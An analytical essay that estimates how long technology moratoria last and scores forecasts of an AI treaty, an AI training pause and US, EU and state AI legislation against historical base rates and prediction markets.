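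Halts were much more likely to end in their first six years than later. In that period, the 13 halts ran for a combined 57 years and seven of them ended, a hazard rate of about 12% a year. The remaining six ran for another 177 years and only one ended, a rate of about 0.6% a year. The rate falls partly because the fragile halts end first, as with the constitutional amendments, so a halt does not necessarily become safe by surviving six years. The seven halts that ended early had all been adopted by scientists, funders or governments acting without a law, while the six imposed by law or treaty all lasted at least ten years.

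This does not show that passing a law makes a halt last. Legislators may mainly prohibit activities that few people want to resume, and the US test halt has continued for more than 25 years since its legal prohibition ended.

### How far the median moves

No halt in the table ended between 5.6 and 32 years after it began, so a small change in the sample can move the median across that gap.

| Change to the 13 cases | Median (years) |
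|---|---|
| None | 5.6 |
| Add the Soviet test halt of 1985–87 and England's fracking halt of 2019–22 | 4.8 |
| Drop Antarctic mining and California's nuclear plants | 4.8 |
| Add bans on nuclear plants in West Virginia (1996–2022) and Kentucky (1984–2017) | 26 |
| Drop the two halts by scientists | 32 |

All four added cases could reasonably be in the table. The Federation of American Scientists lists the Soviet halt to nuclear testing, which Mikhail Gorbachev announced in July 1985 and extended several times while the United States kept testing. The British government lifted England's halt on fracking, a method of extracting gas from rock, in September 2022 and reimposed it a month later. The two state bans are as genuine as Wisconsin's, but adding every such state would make the sample mostly about American nuclear plants.

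Decisions about individual cases matter as much. The EU's approval of May 2004 only allowed imports, and the EU approved no new GM crop for growing until March 2010. Using the later date as the end of the moratorium doubles the median to 11.4 years. The genome editing entry covers only US law, but scientists at an international summit in December 2015 said it would be irresponsible to create edited babies yet. The Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced in November 2018 that he had done so. Recording the summit statement as the start of a three-year halt that ended in a breach would lower the median to 4.8 years. If Norway's return to whaling counted as the end of the whaling halt, the median would not change, but the share of moratoria still running after 32 years would fall from 37% to 29%.

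The sample is also biased toward long or dramatic halts, because historians remember those and probably miss many that a laboratory or ministry dropped after a few weeks. Five of the 13 cases are about nuclear technology, and two of those share a waste problem, so the cases are not independent. A forecaster estimating how long a new halt will last would do better to compare it with the few most similar cases than to use the median.

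### Can governments hold back a valuable technology?

Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, argues in *The Coming Wave* (2023) that general-purpose technologies, meaning those with uses throughout the economy, spread by default. The Ottoman Empire resisted the printing press and Japan's rulers shut out foreign technology, but both eventually relented. He sees nuclear weapons as a partial exception because they are so hard to build.

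The legal scholar Matthijs Maas is more hopeful in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). He lists dozens of technologies that governments delayed or abandoned, including radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet computer network and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered. He thinks the true number is higher, because a weapon that nobody built leaves few records. People also tend to assume in hindsight that an abandoned technology would never have worked.

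Like the list of famous responses to shocks, Maas's list leaves out the failures, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate. His reasons for abandonment include cost, bureaucratic infighting and lack of interest as well as fear of the risks, and only some of these would help a government that wanted to stop a technology others were eager to build. Suleyman's cases are biased in the other direction, because general-purpose technologies are by definition ones that spread widely.

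They also measure success over different periods. The Ottoman Empire resisted printing in Turkish until 1727, almost three centuries after Gutenberg. The restriction failed if its aim was to stop printing forever, but a forecaster asked in 1500 whether it would last another decade should have answered yes. None of the halts in the table has lasted 50 years, so they provide little evidence for or against permanent restraint.

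How much people would gain by continuing probably matters more than whether a technology counts as general-purpose. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Halted activity | Stage when the halt began | Near-term gain from continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic mining | Nobody had mined there commercially | Speculative |
| Heritable genome editing | No method shown to be safe | Small |
| Commercial whaling | Old industry with depleted stocks | Small and falling |
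| New nuclear plants in Wisconsin | Mature, but US utilities had stopped ordering reactors | Small |
| Recombinant DNA | First cloning experiment a year earlier | Small, though large later |
| US nuclear tests, 1992 | More than 1,000 earlier US tests | Moderate, and computer simulations could replace some tests |
| New GM crops in the EU | On sale in the United States since the mid-1990s | Moderate |
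| Nuclear tests, 1958 | Weapon designs improving quickly | Large |

The halt that participants had the most to gain from breaking lasted 2.8 years, and the EU's halt on GM crops lasted 5.6. By the time the EU's halt ended, the United States, Canada and Argentina, which exported GM crops, had challenged it at the World Trade Organization. Most of the halts that lasted for decades required little of the participants, and states likewise find it easy to comply with treaties that require little of them. The 1992 US halt on nuclear tests is the best counterexample, because nuclear weapons remained central to US defence. But it stopped only the explosions, and the laboratories kept working on the weapons.

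These ratings may suffer from the hindsight that Maas describes. Whaling might look more valuable today if the halt had failed and the industry had recovered along with the whales. Still, he accepts that AI lacks several features that made restraint easier in the past. The technologies that were restrained often took years of work without yielding a profitable product, belonged to a single institution that could cancel them, or disgusted the public. Companies already sell AI systems at each stage of development, and several of them compete to build the next one. The nuclear testing halt of 1958 is therefore a closer precedent for a halt on frontier AI than Antarctica is. It covered every country that then had nuclear weapons, and each could still gain from improving them.

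### Halts that never began

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not stop quickly. More than 30,000 people signed it. About 60% of respondents in a 2023 US poll supported the idea, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), but no government imposed a halt and the companies never agreed to one. In May 2023 Google announced that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4.

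The letter's proposal never became a halt, but the letter may have had other effects. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* presents it as the first of several steps that brought AI risk into mainstream politics, including a declaration by 28 countries in November 2023 and the creation of government AI safety institutes. The experts interviewed for *Why They're Worried* (2023) disagreed about the letter and about the right solutions, but they all wanted their field to slow down and consider the consequences.

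A proposal that fails doesn't belong in the survival curve, because it has no duration to measure. Recording it as a halt of zero days would mix up two different questions. Adding ten failed proposals in this way would cut the median from 5.6 years to one, although none of the halts that did begin would have ended any sooner. Leaving failed proposals out of the forecast altogether is just as misleading. The chance that a halt will be in force on a future date is the chance that it begins in time, multiplied by the chance that it then lasts until that date. If, purely for illustration, a proposed halt has a 5% chance of beginning next month, and the curve gives it a 77% chance of lasting three years, the chance that it begins and lasts that long is:

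0.05 × 0.77 ≈ 0.04, or 4%.

Nobody has a reliable rate for how often calls for a moratorium lead to one. Of four of the best-known halts that scientists sought, those on recombinant DNA and H5N1 research began, but the AI pause and a five-year global moratorium on heritable genome editing, proposed by 18 scientists and ethicists in 2019, did not. The true rate is almost certainly below one in two, because obscure calls for a halt are easy to miss. A failed proposal can also succeed later. In 1972, a United Nations conference called for a ten-year halt to whaling, and similar proposals failed in the whaling commission that year and in each of the next two, according to Greenpeace's *International Whaling Commission*. The commission adopted a halt in 1982, only after many countries with no whaling industry had joined, and it took effect more than 13 years after the first call.

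Sometimes it is unclear whether a halt has begun. In April 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. He criticised the open letter calling for a pause and made no promise to stop, so this was not a halt, though a researcher could record it as one. A gap in activity should count as a halt only if the company has committed to it, because otherwise any delay between two products would qualify.

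## How have base rates been used to forecast an AI treaty or pause?

In 2023, Guest made the most detailed base-rate forecast of an AI treaty, estimating that a US–China agreement on AI training would take about four years to reach once both countries were seriously alarmed. He derived most of the four years from base rates, but he had no base rate for whether serious talks would happen. In July 2025, the question *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) on the public forecasting platform Metaculus gave a 19% chance of a treaty before 2030.

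### Guest's five reference classes

Guest forecast an agreement to stop companies and governments from training AI systems likely to be powerful and misaligned, meaning they would pursue goals their developers did not intend. Members would inspect data centres, use chips that log their own activity, and keep those chips from non-members.

He assumed that talks would begin only after a "risk awareness moment", when concern about extreme risks from AI becomes high enough to make extreme measures possible. He estimated how long an agreement would take from then by averaging the times for five classes of past agreements.

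| Reference class | Weight | Mean (years) | Period measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agreements with the Soviet Union or Russia on strategic nuclear arms | 10% | 3.4 | Start of formal talks to signature |
| First agreements to cover key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 | Start of formal talks to signature |
| Nuclear safeguards agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 | Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty to entry into force |
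| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 | First written proposal to signature |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 | First written proposal to signature |

The weighted average is:

0.10 × 3.4 + 0.20 × 3.9 + 0.20 × 9.4 + 0.20 × 2.9 + 0.30 × 3.2 ≈ 4.5 years.

Guest lowered this to four years, with a 90% interval of two to eight, mainly because he expected governments afraid of a catastrophe to negotiate faster than those in the past cases. He kept the adjustment small partly because even frightened governments might stall while they learned which safety measures worked. The four years include the time between the alarm and the start of talks, which he expected to be only months.

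When Guest first published his table, the column for the mean listed the longest negotiating time for each class. He later corrected it, and the corrected figures do produce his 4.5 years.

### One class adds more than a year

The 9.4-year mean measures something different from the other four. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency under a safeguards agreement. Guest counted from the date a state joined the treaty to the date its safeguards agreement came into force, so the figure includes any delay before talks began or after signature. The treaty allows 18 months from the start of talks. The mean therefore probably reflects how little urgency many governments felt, as well as how hard the talks were.

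Dropping this class and rescaling the other weights to add up to 100% gives:

(0.34 + 0.78 + 0.58 + 0.96) / 0.80 ≈ 3.3 years.

The other four means are between 2.9 and 3.9 years, so their relative weights make little difference. Each ten percentage points of weight on the safeguards agreements adds about 0.6 years to the weighted mean. One reason to keep the safeguards agreements is that an AI agreement would also need inspections, but they belong in a forecast of when inspections become binding rather than when governments sign.

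This choice greatly affects a forecast with a near deadline. Guest pictured a roughly lognormal distribution, in which taking twice the median time is as likely as taking half of it. With his four-year median and his interval, the chance of finishing within three years is about 25%. If he had started from 3.3 years and subtracted the same half year, the median would have been 2.8 years and the chance would have been about 57%, assuming the same relative spread.

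The classes also overlap. The great-power security agreements are a subset of the multilateral agreements, so half of the total weight goes to Simonelli's dataset. Guest acknowledged that this overlap makes the average look more certain than it is.

### The chance of serious talks

Guest put the chance of serious US–China negotiations at about 40%. His estimate assumed that policymakers and the public in both countries had become alarmed, and that people worried about AI's long-term risks were pushing hard for an agreement. He multiplied a 60% chance that the United States and some allies would informally agree on what they wanted from China by a 70% chance that serious talks would then follow.

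Neither number comes from a base rate. Guest had no data on how often governments conclude proposed agreements, and weighed arguments instead. An agreement would reduce a danger that the United States and China both took seriously by then, but the United States might not trust China to comply, and either country might reject intrusive inspections.

He also assumed that serious talks would eventually succeed unless a catastrophe came first, but the record of trade negotiations suggests that some would fail. If 53% of talks succeed, as in Konken's count, the chance of an agreement falls from 40% to about 21%. If 83% succeed, as in Baccini's, it falls to about 33%. Trade may be a poor guide to talks about a shared danger, but assuming certain success is harder to defend than using trade's success rates.

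Combining the steps gives an uncertain result. If the risk awareness moment comes on 1 January 2027, Guest's figures give a 0.40 × 0.25, or 10%, chance of a signed agreement before 2030. Excluding the safeguards class raises this to 0.40 × 0.57, or about 23%. Allowing for failed talks would lower both estimates.

Supporters of a treaty sometimes use history to argue for one rather than to forecast it. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a proposed treaty, cites precedents to argue that the treaty's terms are "not totally unprecedented". These precedents show that such terms are possible, but not how likely they are to be adopted.

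### A follow-up from Bristol

Guest did not estimate whether an agreement would come in time to reduce the risk. A follow-up from the Bristol AI Safety Centre tried to, and concluded that there was at least a 40% chance of having enough time. This figure is not the chance that an agreement will be reached.

The follow-up adopted Guest's four years, although its author had first guessed one to two. It also used his estimate that an agreement had a 70% chance of taking effect within six months of signature. Guest counted an agreement that was either fully in force or "informally mostly followed", but the follow-up described the 70% as the chance of legal force. Few of the treaties covered earlier took effect within six months, and the US Senate alone can take longer than that.

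The author expected an agreement to stop being useful around two years before the arrival of "transformative" AI, meaning software that could raise world economic growth above 20% a year. A literature review had put the median arrival date at 2045. An earlier arrival would leave less time for an agreement. The author reached the 40% figure by judgement rather than with a formula.

The follow-up's main dated prediction was a 60% chance of a risk awareness moment among policymakers by 2026. It listed possible triggers: direct advice to senior US legislators, serious incidents, a leap in capability such as GPT-5, and calls from influential people for urgent measures. By December 2026, most of these had happened. OpenAI had released GPT-5 and later models, AI agents had broken into government websites, and the heads of leading AI companies had called for a slowdown. Concern about catastrophic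 risks had also put AI at the top of the agenda for a US–China summit, according to Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

It is less clear whether this amounts to a risk awareness moment. In November 2026 President Trump still opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The prediction did well on the triggers, but it cannot be scored properly because its author didn't specify how much concern would count. "By 2026" is also ambiguous, since the government website breaches happened during that year and count only if the deadline was the end of it.

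The follow-up also gave a 44% chance that US policymakers were already having such a moment in 2023. For China, it gave 54% in one place and 57% in another. If policymakers were having one then, Guest's interval for a signed agreement runs from 2025 to 2031, so the lack of an agreement in December 2026 is not yet strong evidence against his forecast.

### Metaculus forecasts of a treaty

The Metaculus question asks whether the United States and China will both be party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development. In July 2025, its forecasts were 19% by 2030, 30% by 2035 and 40% by 2040. The 2025 option resolved as "no" on 1 January 2025, so each deadline appears to fall at the start of the year named.

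To convert these into yearly chances, a forecaster divides the probability of no treaty at the end of each period by the probability at its start, then takes the root for the number of years. For 2030 to 2035:

1 − (0.70 / 0.81)^(1/5) ≈ 0.029, or 2.9% a year.

| Period | Chance of a treaty by the end | Implied yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 to January 2030 | 19% | 4.6% |
| January 2030 to January 2035 | 30% | 2.9% |
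| January 2035 to January 2040 | 40% | 3.0% |

The forecasters therefore thought a treaty was more likely in any given year of the late 2020s than in any year of the 2030s. They may have expected interest in a treaty to peak early. They may also have chosen a plausible number for each deadline without checking what the numbers implied together.

The forecasts changed little in the months before the 2026 US–China talks. According to Metaculus, they were 20%, 30% and 37% in October 2024. By August 2025, Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* showed 16% by 2030 and 25% by 2035.

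A forecast with a fixed deadline should fall as time passes without the event. If the chance of the event is a steady 4.6% a year, the 19% forecast from July 2025 would have fallen to about 13% by early December 2026. Since that forecast, the two governments have begun talking regularly about AI, which is a reason to raise it. A forecaster should make both adjustments, because the 19% includes neither.

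The wording of the question matters more than any of these changes. Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* asks whether the two countries will have signed a treaty, not whether they will be party to one. Around the start of 2025 its forecasts were 35% by 2030, 59% by 2035 and 71% by 2040, nearly twice as high as those for being party to one. Only 19 people had forecast, so some of the gap may come from who took part. But countries can also sign a treaty without becoming party to it. Both countries signed the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996 and neither has ratified it, so a similar AI treaty would count only for the question about signing.

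Forecasters gave much lower odds to a more specific treaty. In October 2025, Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal* (2021) put the chance that the United States would sign a ban on autonomous weapons before 2031 at 5%. The two forecasts are compatible, because "any" treaty that monitors AI development could be weak, while a ban would require the United States to give up a type of weapon.

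### A market on a pause

Forecasts of a pause are harder to compare with history. On 10 October 2026, traders on the betting site Polymarket gave a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of that month (24/7 Wall St., *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month*, 2026).

A simple base rate would be far lower. If no leading company paused training in the 42 months from April 2023, just after the open letter calling for a pause, through September 2026, Laplace's rule gives about a 2% chance (1/44) of a pause in the next month. A 40% chance every three weeks would also make a pause within a year almost certain. Traders presumably had a particular development in mind, or expected the market to count something modest as a pause.

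Even a correct forecast of this kind would be weak evidence about a general halt. One company can stop training for a week while its competitors continue, and the table of past moratoria includes no pause that short or narrow.

### US–China talks on AI

The United States and China agreed in November 2023 to hold formal talks on AI and met in Geneva six months later, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). The most significant result came in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed not to give AI control of nuclear weapons. Carnegie Endowment (2026) attributes the limited progress partly to the two sides' different expectations for the talks.

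Talks resumed under President Trump. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, after Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep AI models away from non-state groups, and China confirmed plans for an intergovernmental dialogue. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session took place in September as part of trade consultations.

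Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, the governments formally established the dialogue and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as promising the next exchange "by November 2026" but the Chinese government as promising it "in November 2026". A meeting in October would have fit only the White House's wording, which could matter for a forecasting question.

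Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

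How long these talks have lasted depends on the starting date:

| Starting date | Event | Time to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Agreement to hold talks | About 3 years |
| May 2024 | First official talks, in Geneva | 2.6 years |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi agree to a dialogue | 7 months |
| September 2026 | First session of the new dialogue | Less than 3 months |

The governments have agreed only to exchange views, so by the standards of most datasets, no treaty negotiation has begun. If the talks since 2023 did count as one, it would already have lasted longer than the average negotiation in Simonelli's data. If the September summit counts as Guest's risk awareness moment, his central estimate for a signature is late 2030, but only if serious talks follow.

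The incident channel most resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. The two governments signed their first agreement limiting strategic nuclear weapons in May 1972, almost nine years later. One case is not enough to estimate a base rate, but it is a reason not to treat a communication channel as a sign that an agreement on limits is close.

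Policy experts do not expect the talks to produce an arms control treaty. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts that the process will take at least one to two years and points out that neither government has a single agency clearly in charge of evaluating the most advanced models. The Carnegie Endowment argues that the United States should refuse to trade access to advanced chips for Chinese safety commitments, and calls a grand bargain unrealistic. The United States tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

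### The pacing proposals of 2026

Several proposals in 2026 aimed to slow AI development without a general pause. They need different reference classes because each requires agreement from a different group of people.

| Proposal | Who would have to act | Closest reference class |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Governments, starting with the United States | Technical work before arms control talks |
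| Amodei's plan, November | US Congress | Major federal laws |
| Altman and Brockman's plan, November | AI companies | Voluntary commitments |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Both governments | Hotlines and joint statements |

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask for a halt, so the record of failed calls for moratoria is only a loose guide. A better precedent is the July 1958 conference in Geneva, where scientists studied how to detect nuclear tests. Test ban talks opened that October, but the Partial Test Ban Treaty came five years after the conference and did not ban underground tests, which were the hardest to tell apart from earthquakes.

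Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause but proposes legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Companies would have to assess their models' risks and admit outside evaluators, and the government could block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The moratorium survival curve doesn't fit this 60-to-90-day wait, because the law would set the length of the wait and nobody would have to decide to resume. US merger law is a closer match. Since the 1970s it has required companies planning large mergers to notify regulators and then wait, usually for 30 days. The main uncertainty in Amodei's plan is whether Congress will pass it, so a forecaster should begin with Congress's record on major AI laws.

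On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time. The proposal resembles the safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul, but the 60% rate for those promises is for producing a document on time. Anthropic's promise to hold back training, which lasted less than two and a half years, is the better precedent for a promise to stop at a threshold.

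The companies would first have to agree on how to measure the limits. OpenAI suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A forecast that companies will "agree to limits" should therefore specify whether a joint statement is enough or whether they must also adopt a common measure and a numerical limit.

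## How have forecasts of AI legislation fared?

Forecasters who expected the US Congress to regulate AI before 2025 or before 2026 were wrong. Those who expected new AI laws in the EU, California and New York were more often right. Across seven forecasts with known outcomes, crowds of forecasters did slightly better than simple base rates, but only because of one bill that California's governor vetoed.

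### Hammond's bet against the base rate

In August 2023 Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, bet Ezra Brodey that Congress would pass "major AI regulation" before 2025. If a qualifying bill became law by 10 January 2025, Brodey would pay Hammond $400. Otherwise Hammond would pay Brodey $800. If p is the chance of such a law, Hammond breaks even when:

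400p = 800(1 − p), so p = 2/3.

The bet was therefore worth making only if the chance was above 67%. But Hammond's article announcing it, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Will There Be Major AI Legislation Before 2025?* (2023), said only that the chance was higher than most people thought, though it might not be high in absolute terms. A 50% chance would fit that description and would have cost him $200 on average.

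Hammond accepted that Congress usually does nothing, had unfinished defence and aviation bills, and faced an election year. But he set the base rate aside, arguing that Congress alternates between long quiet periods and sudden bursts of legislation, so its recent record is a poor guide. His main example was the $2.2 trillion CARES Act, which Congress passed about two weeks after the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic. He expected AI to cause a similar shock within 12 to 18 months. He also thought that AI companies' requests for regulation would make legislation more likely, and that Democrats would want to act before they lost the Senate.

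This argument works only if the jolt comes in time and Congress responds. If a law was impossible without a jolt, even an 80% chance of the jolt and an 80% chance that Congress then responds would give a law only a 64% chance (0.80 × 0.80), which is too low to justify the bet.

The terms were generous to Hammond. The matching prediction market, *Will the U.S. Congress pass, by January 10, 2025, a major bill*, lists 20 provisions, any one of which would have been enough. They include requiring AI systems that imitate people to disclose that they are AI, and banning voice cloning. Congress passed no bill that clearly met any of them, so Hammond lost. Center for AI Policy's *The Cost of Congressional Inaction on AI Legislation* (2025) reports that leaders in both chambers had wanted comprehensive legislation and had bipartisan support for acting.

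Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. A forecast of 67% for Hammond's bet scores 0.44. One such miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because events given a 67% chance should fail to happen about a third of the time.

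Hammond may have been wrong mainly about the timing. President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025, about four months after the deadline. The act restricts the publication of AI-generated intimate images, and a lenient judge might have counted it as a restriction on a high-risk use of AI, which was one of the 20 provisions. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that by September 2026 lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI development, though they might not act quickly.

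### What counted as a federal AI law in 2025?

The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked forecasters whether the U.S. federal government would "enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes regulation of artificial intelligence systems", or of their development, before 1 January 2026. To count, the law had to mention AI explicitly, create binding requirements and target AI specifically. Executive orders, funding, studies and general privacy laws did not count.

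Judging by RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, the consensus forecast was about 4% on 1 May 2025. It had dropped to 1% by 17 July and was still 1% in mid-December. The question resolved as "no".

Around May 2025, a contract in the betting exchange Kalshi's market *AI regulation becomes federal law this year?* was priced at 45 cents and would pay $1 if a bill regulating AI became law in 2025. That price implies a chance of about 45%, more than ten times the RAND figure. Congress had just passed the Take It Down Act, and some traders may have expected it to count as a bill regulating AI.

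The Take It Down Act did not qualify. Robinhood's *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025*, which describes a contract with nearly the same terms, explains that the act covers only publishing fake images, not creating, training or using large language models. Late in the year, the implied chance on Kalshi was down to 6%, according to Quiver Quantitative. Anyone who had bought at 45 cents because they correctly expected Congress to pass the act still lost money.

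The law firm Steptoe (2026) does list the act as enacted AI legislation. If both questions had used Steptoe's list, they would have resolved as "yes". RAND's 4% would have scored 0.92 instead of 0.002, and Kalshi's 45% would have scored 0.30 instead of 0.20. Kalshi's crowd would have been more accurate than RAND's, even though Congress had done nothing different.

Traders on Manifold, a site where people mostly bet play money, thought some kinds of AI law were much more likely than others. At one point, the market *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law* showed a 43% chance that Congress would restrict pornographic deepfakes before 3 January 2027, and a 13% chance that it would restrict AI models above a certain size or amount of computing power.

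### Forecasts in Europe and the states

The answer to a forecasting question about EU legislation can depend on which stage the question names. Good Judgment Open's *Will the adopted EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act be published* (2023) had a deadline of 25 May 2024. National governments gave the act final approval on 21 May, but the official text did not appear until July, so the question resolved as "no". The crowd's final forecast of 16% was good. A question about final approval by the same date would have resolved as "yes".

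Other forecasts on the AI Act look impressive mainly because forecasters made them late. The final Metaculus prediction for PhilippSchoenegger's *When will the EU pass the AI Act?* (2021) was 30 May 2024, nine days off. Forecasters also ended at 99% on RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison's *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* (2023), which covered the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. By then negotiators had settled most of the text.

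Crowds have also underestimated change. Metaculus forecasters gave only a 25% chance to *Will the European Parliament pass rules granting AI personhood, among other provisions?*, which resolved as "yes". This was probably because the Parliament passed a resolution in 2017 asking the Commission to consider a legal status for robots, though it granted them no rights. Manifold's *Will the EU announce the creation of a new agency to oversee* had only five traders and stood at 32% before resolving as "yes". It presumably did so because the Commission created its AI Office, which is a department rather than a separate agency.

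Traders correctly doubted that California's SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from frontier AI, would become law. Before Governor Newsom vetoed it, Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* gave a 17% chance that he would sign it and a 6% chance that it would become law without his signature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Governor Signs AI Governance Measures into Law* (2024) notes that he signed three other AI bills into law. Traders had given a 61% chance to SB 942, on identifying AI-generated content, which also became law that year.

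The next year, Manifold at one point showed a 47% chance that California would pass an AI safety bill in 2025, and the state passed SB 53 that year. Good Judgment Open's *Will the State of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)* (2025) showed 59% for New York's frontier safety law, which the governor signed in December.

### Scoring the crowds against base rates

The table compares seven crowd forecasts with base rates from earlier sections. For a federal law, Laplace's rule gave a one-in-six chance per two-year Congress. Eight months of 2025 remained when the crowds made these forecasts, so the chance is:

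1 − (5/6)^(8/24) ≈ 0.06, or 6%.

The base rate for a governor signing a bill is 87%, the share that Newsom signed in one recent year. The base rate for a California safety law passing is 33%, the result of Laplace's rule after one failed attempt. For the European Parliament endorsing its negotiating position, the base rate is 85%, the middle of the range for the share of Commission proposals that become law. The crowd forecast for the Parliament vote comes from Metaculus' *Will the EU Parliament endorse a negotiating mandate for the AI Act* (2023).

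| Event | Crowd | Base rate | Happened? | Crowd's Brier score | Base rate's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal AI law in 2025 (RAND) | 4% | 6% | No | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Federal AI law in 2025 (Kalshi) | 45% | 6% | No | 0.203 | 0.004 |
| SB 1047 becomes law | 23% | 87% | No | 0.053 | 0.757 |
| SB 942 becomes law | 61% | 87% | Yes | 0.152 | 0.017 |
| California AI safety law in 2025 | 47% | 33% | Yes | 0.281 | 0.449 |
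| RAISE Act becomes law | 59% | 87% | Yes | 0.168 | 0.017 |
| Parliament's position on the AI Act by 15 June 2023 | 62% | 85% | Yes | 0.144 | 0.023 |
| **Average** | | | | **0.14** | **0.18** |

Both averages are better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. Always saying 0% would have earned a perfect score on the federal questions but an average of 0.57 overall, because four of the seven events happened.

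The crowds' advantage comes entirely from SB 1047. Without that bill, the base rates average 0.09 and the crowds 0.16. The 87% signature rate covers hundreds of bills that hardly anyone opposed, and traders knew that SB 1047 was unusually controversial. They were also less confident than the base rate about SB 942 and the RAISE Act, which made their scores on those two bills worse.

The result also depends on the date of the crowd forecast. The RAISE forecast had jumped by 28 percentage points in the previous 24 hours. Using the earlier figure of 31% would raise the crowds' average to 0.19, slightly worse than the base rates.

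Seven questions are too few to show which method is better. The gap between the two averages is 0.04, with a standard error of about 0.12. If future questions varied as much as these, it would take about 280 of them to distinguish a gap of that size from chance. Even that estimate assumes the questions are independent, but two of these concern the same Congress in the same year, and two concern decisions by the same governor in the same month. The base rates are also imperfect. The 85%, for example, is the rate at which proposals eventually become law, but the question was about a vote within two weeks. It is also easier to pick a sensible base rate in hindsight.

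### Forecasts of a federal override

The table omits forecasts about whether Congress would stop states from regulating AI because the available numbers probably come too late to be informative. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025) showed a 3% chance that the Senate would pass a budget bill containing a moratorium on state AI rules. That figure had not changed for a month, so it probably dates from after the Senate removed the moratorium in July 2025. The same is likely true of the 0.1% in Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025), which opened the day before the vote.

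Senators changed the proposal while people were betting on it, making federal broadband money conditional on states accepting the moratorium. A trader in Manifold's *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?* had to ask whether this version would count. Good Judgment Open had avoided the problem by stating in advance that a moratorium tied to funding would count.

State of AI's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* describes a two-part prediction that Trump would issue an executive order against state AI laws and the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. Trump issued an order in December 2025, and State of AI calls the prediction "partially resolved", but it comes true only if the court also finds the order unconstitutional. The prediction can't be given a Brier score because it didn't include a probability.

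### Forecasts that are still open

Most open forecasting questions on federal AI law close within weeks. The Polymarket odds come from Miller (2026), *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027*. The other forecasts come from two Manifold questions (*Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute* and *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?*), a Kalshi contract shown in Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*, and Metaculus.

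| Event | Deadline | Forecast | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal AI safety law (Polymarket) | End of 2026 | 13% | 30 May 2026 |
| Federal AI safety law or executive order (Manifold) | End of 2026 | 26% | Undated |
| Federal law restricting large language models (Kalshi) | 1 January 2027 | 32% | Undated |
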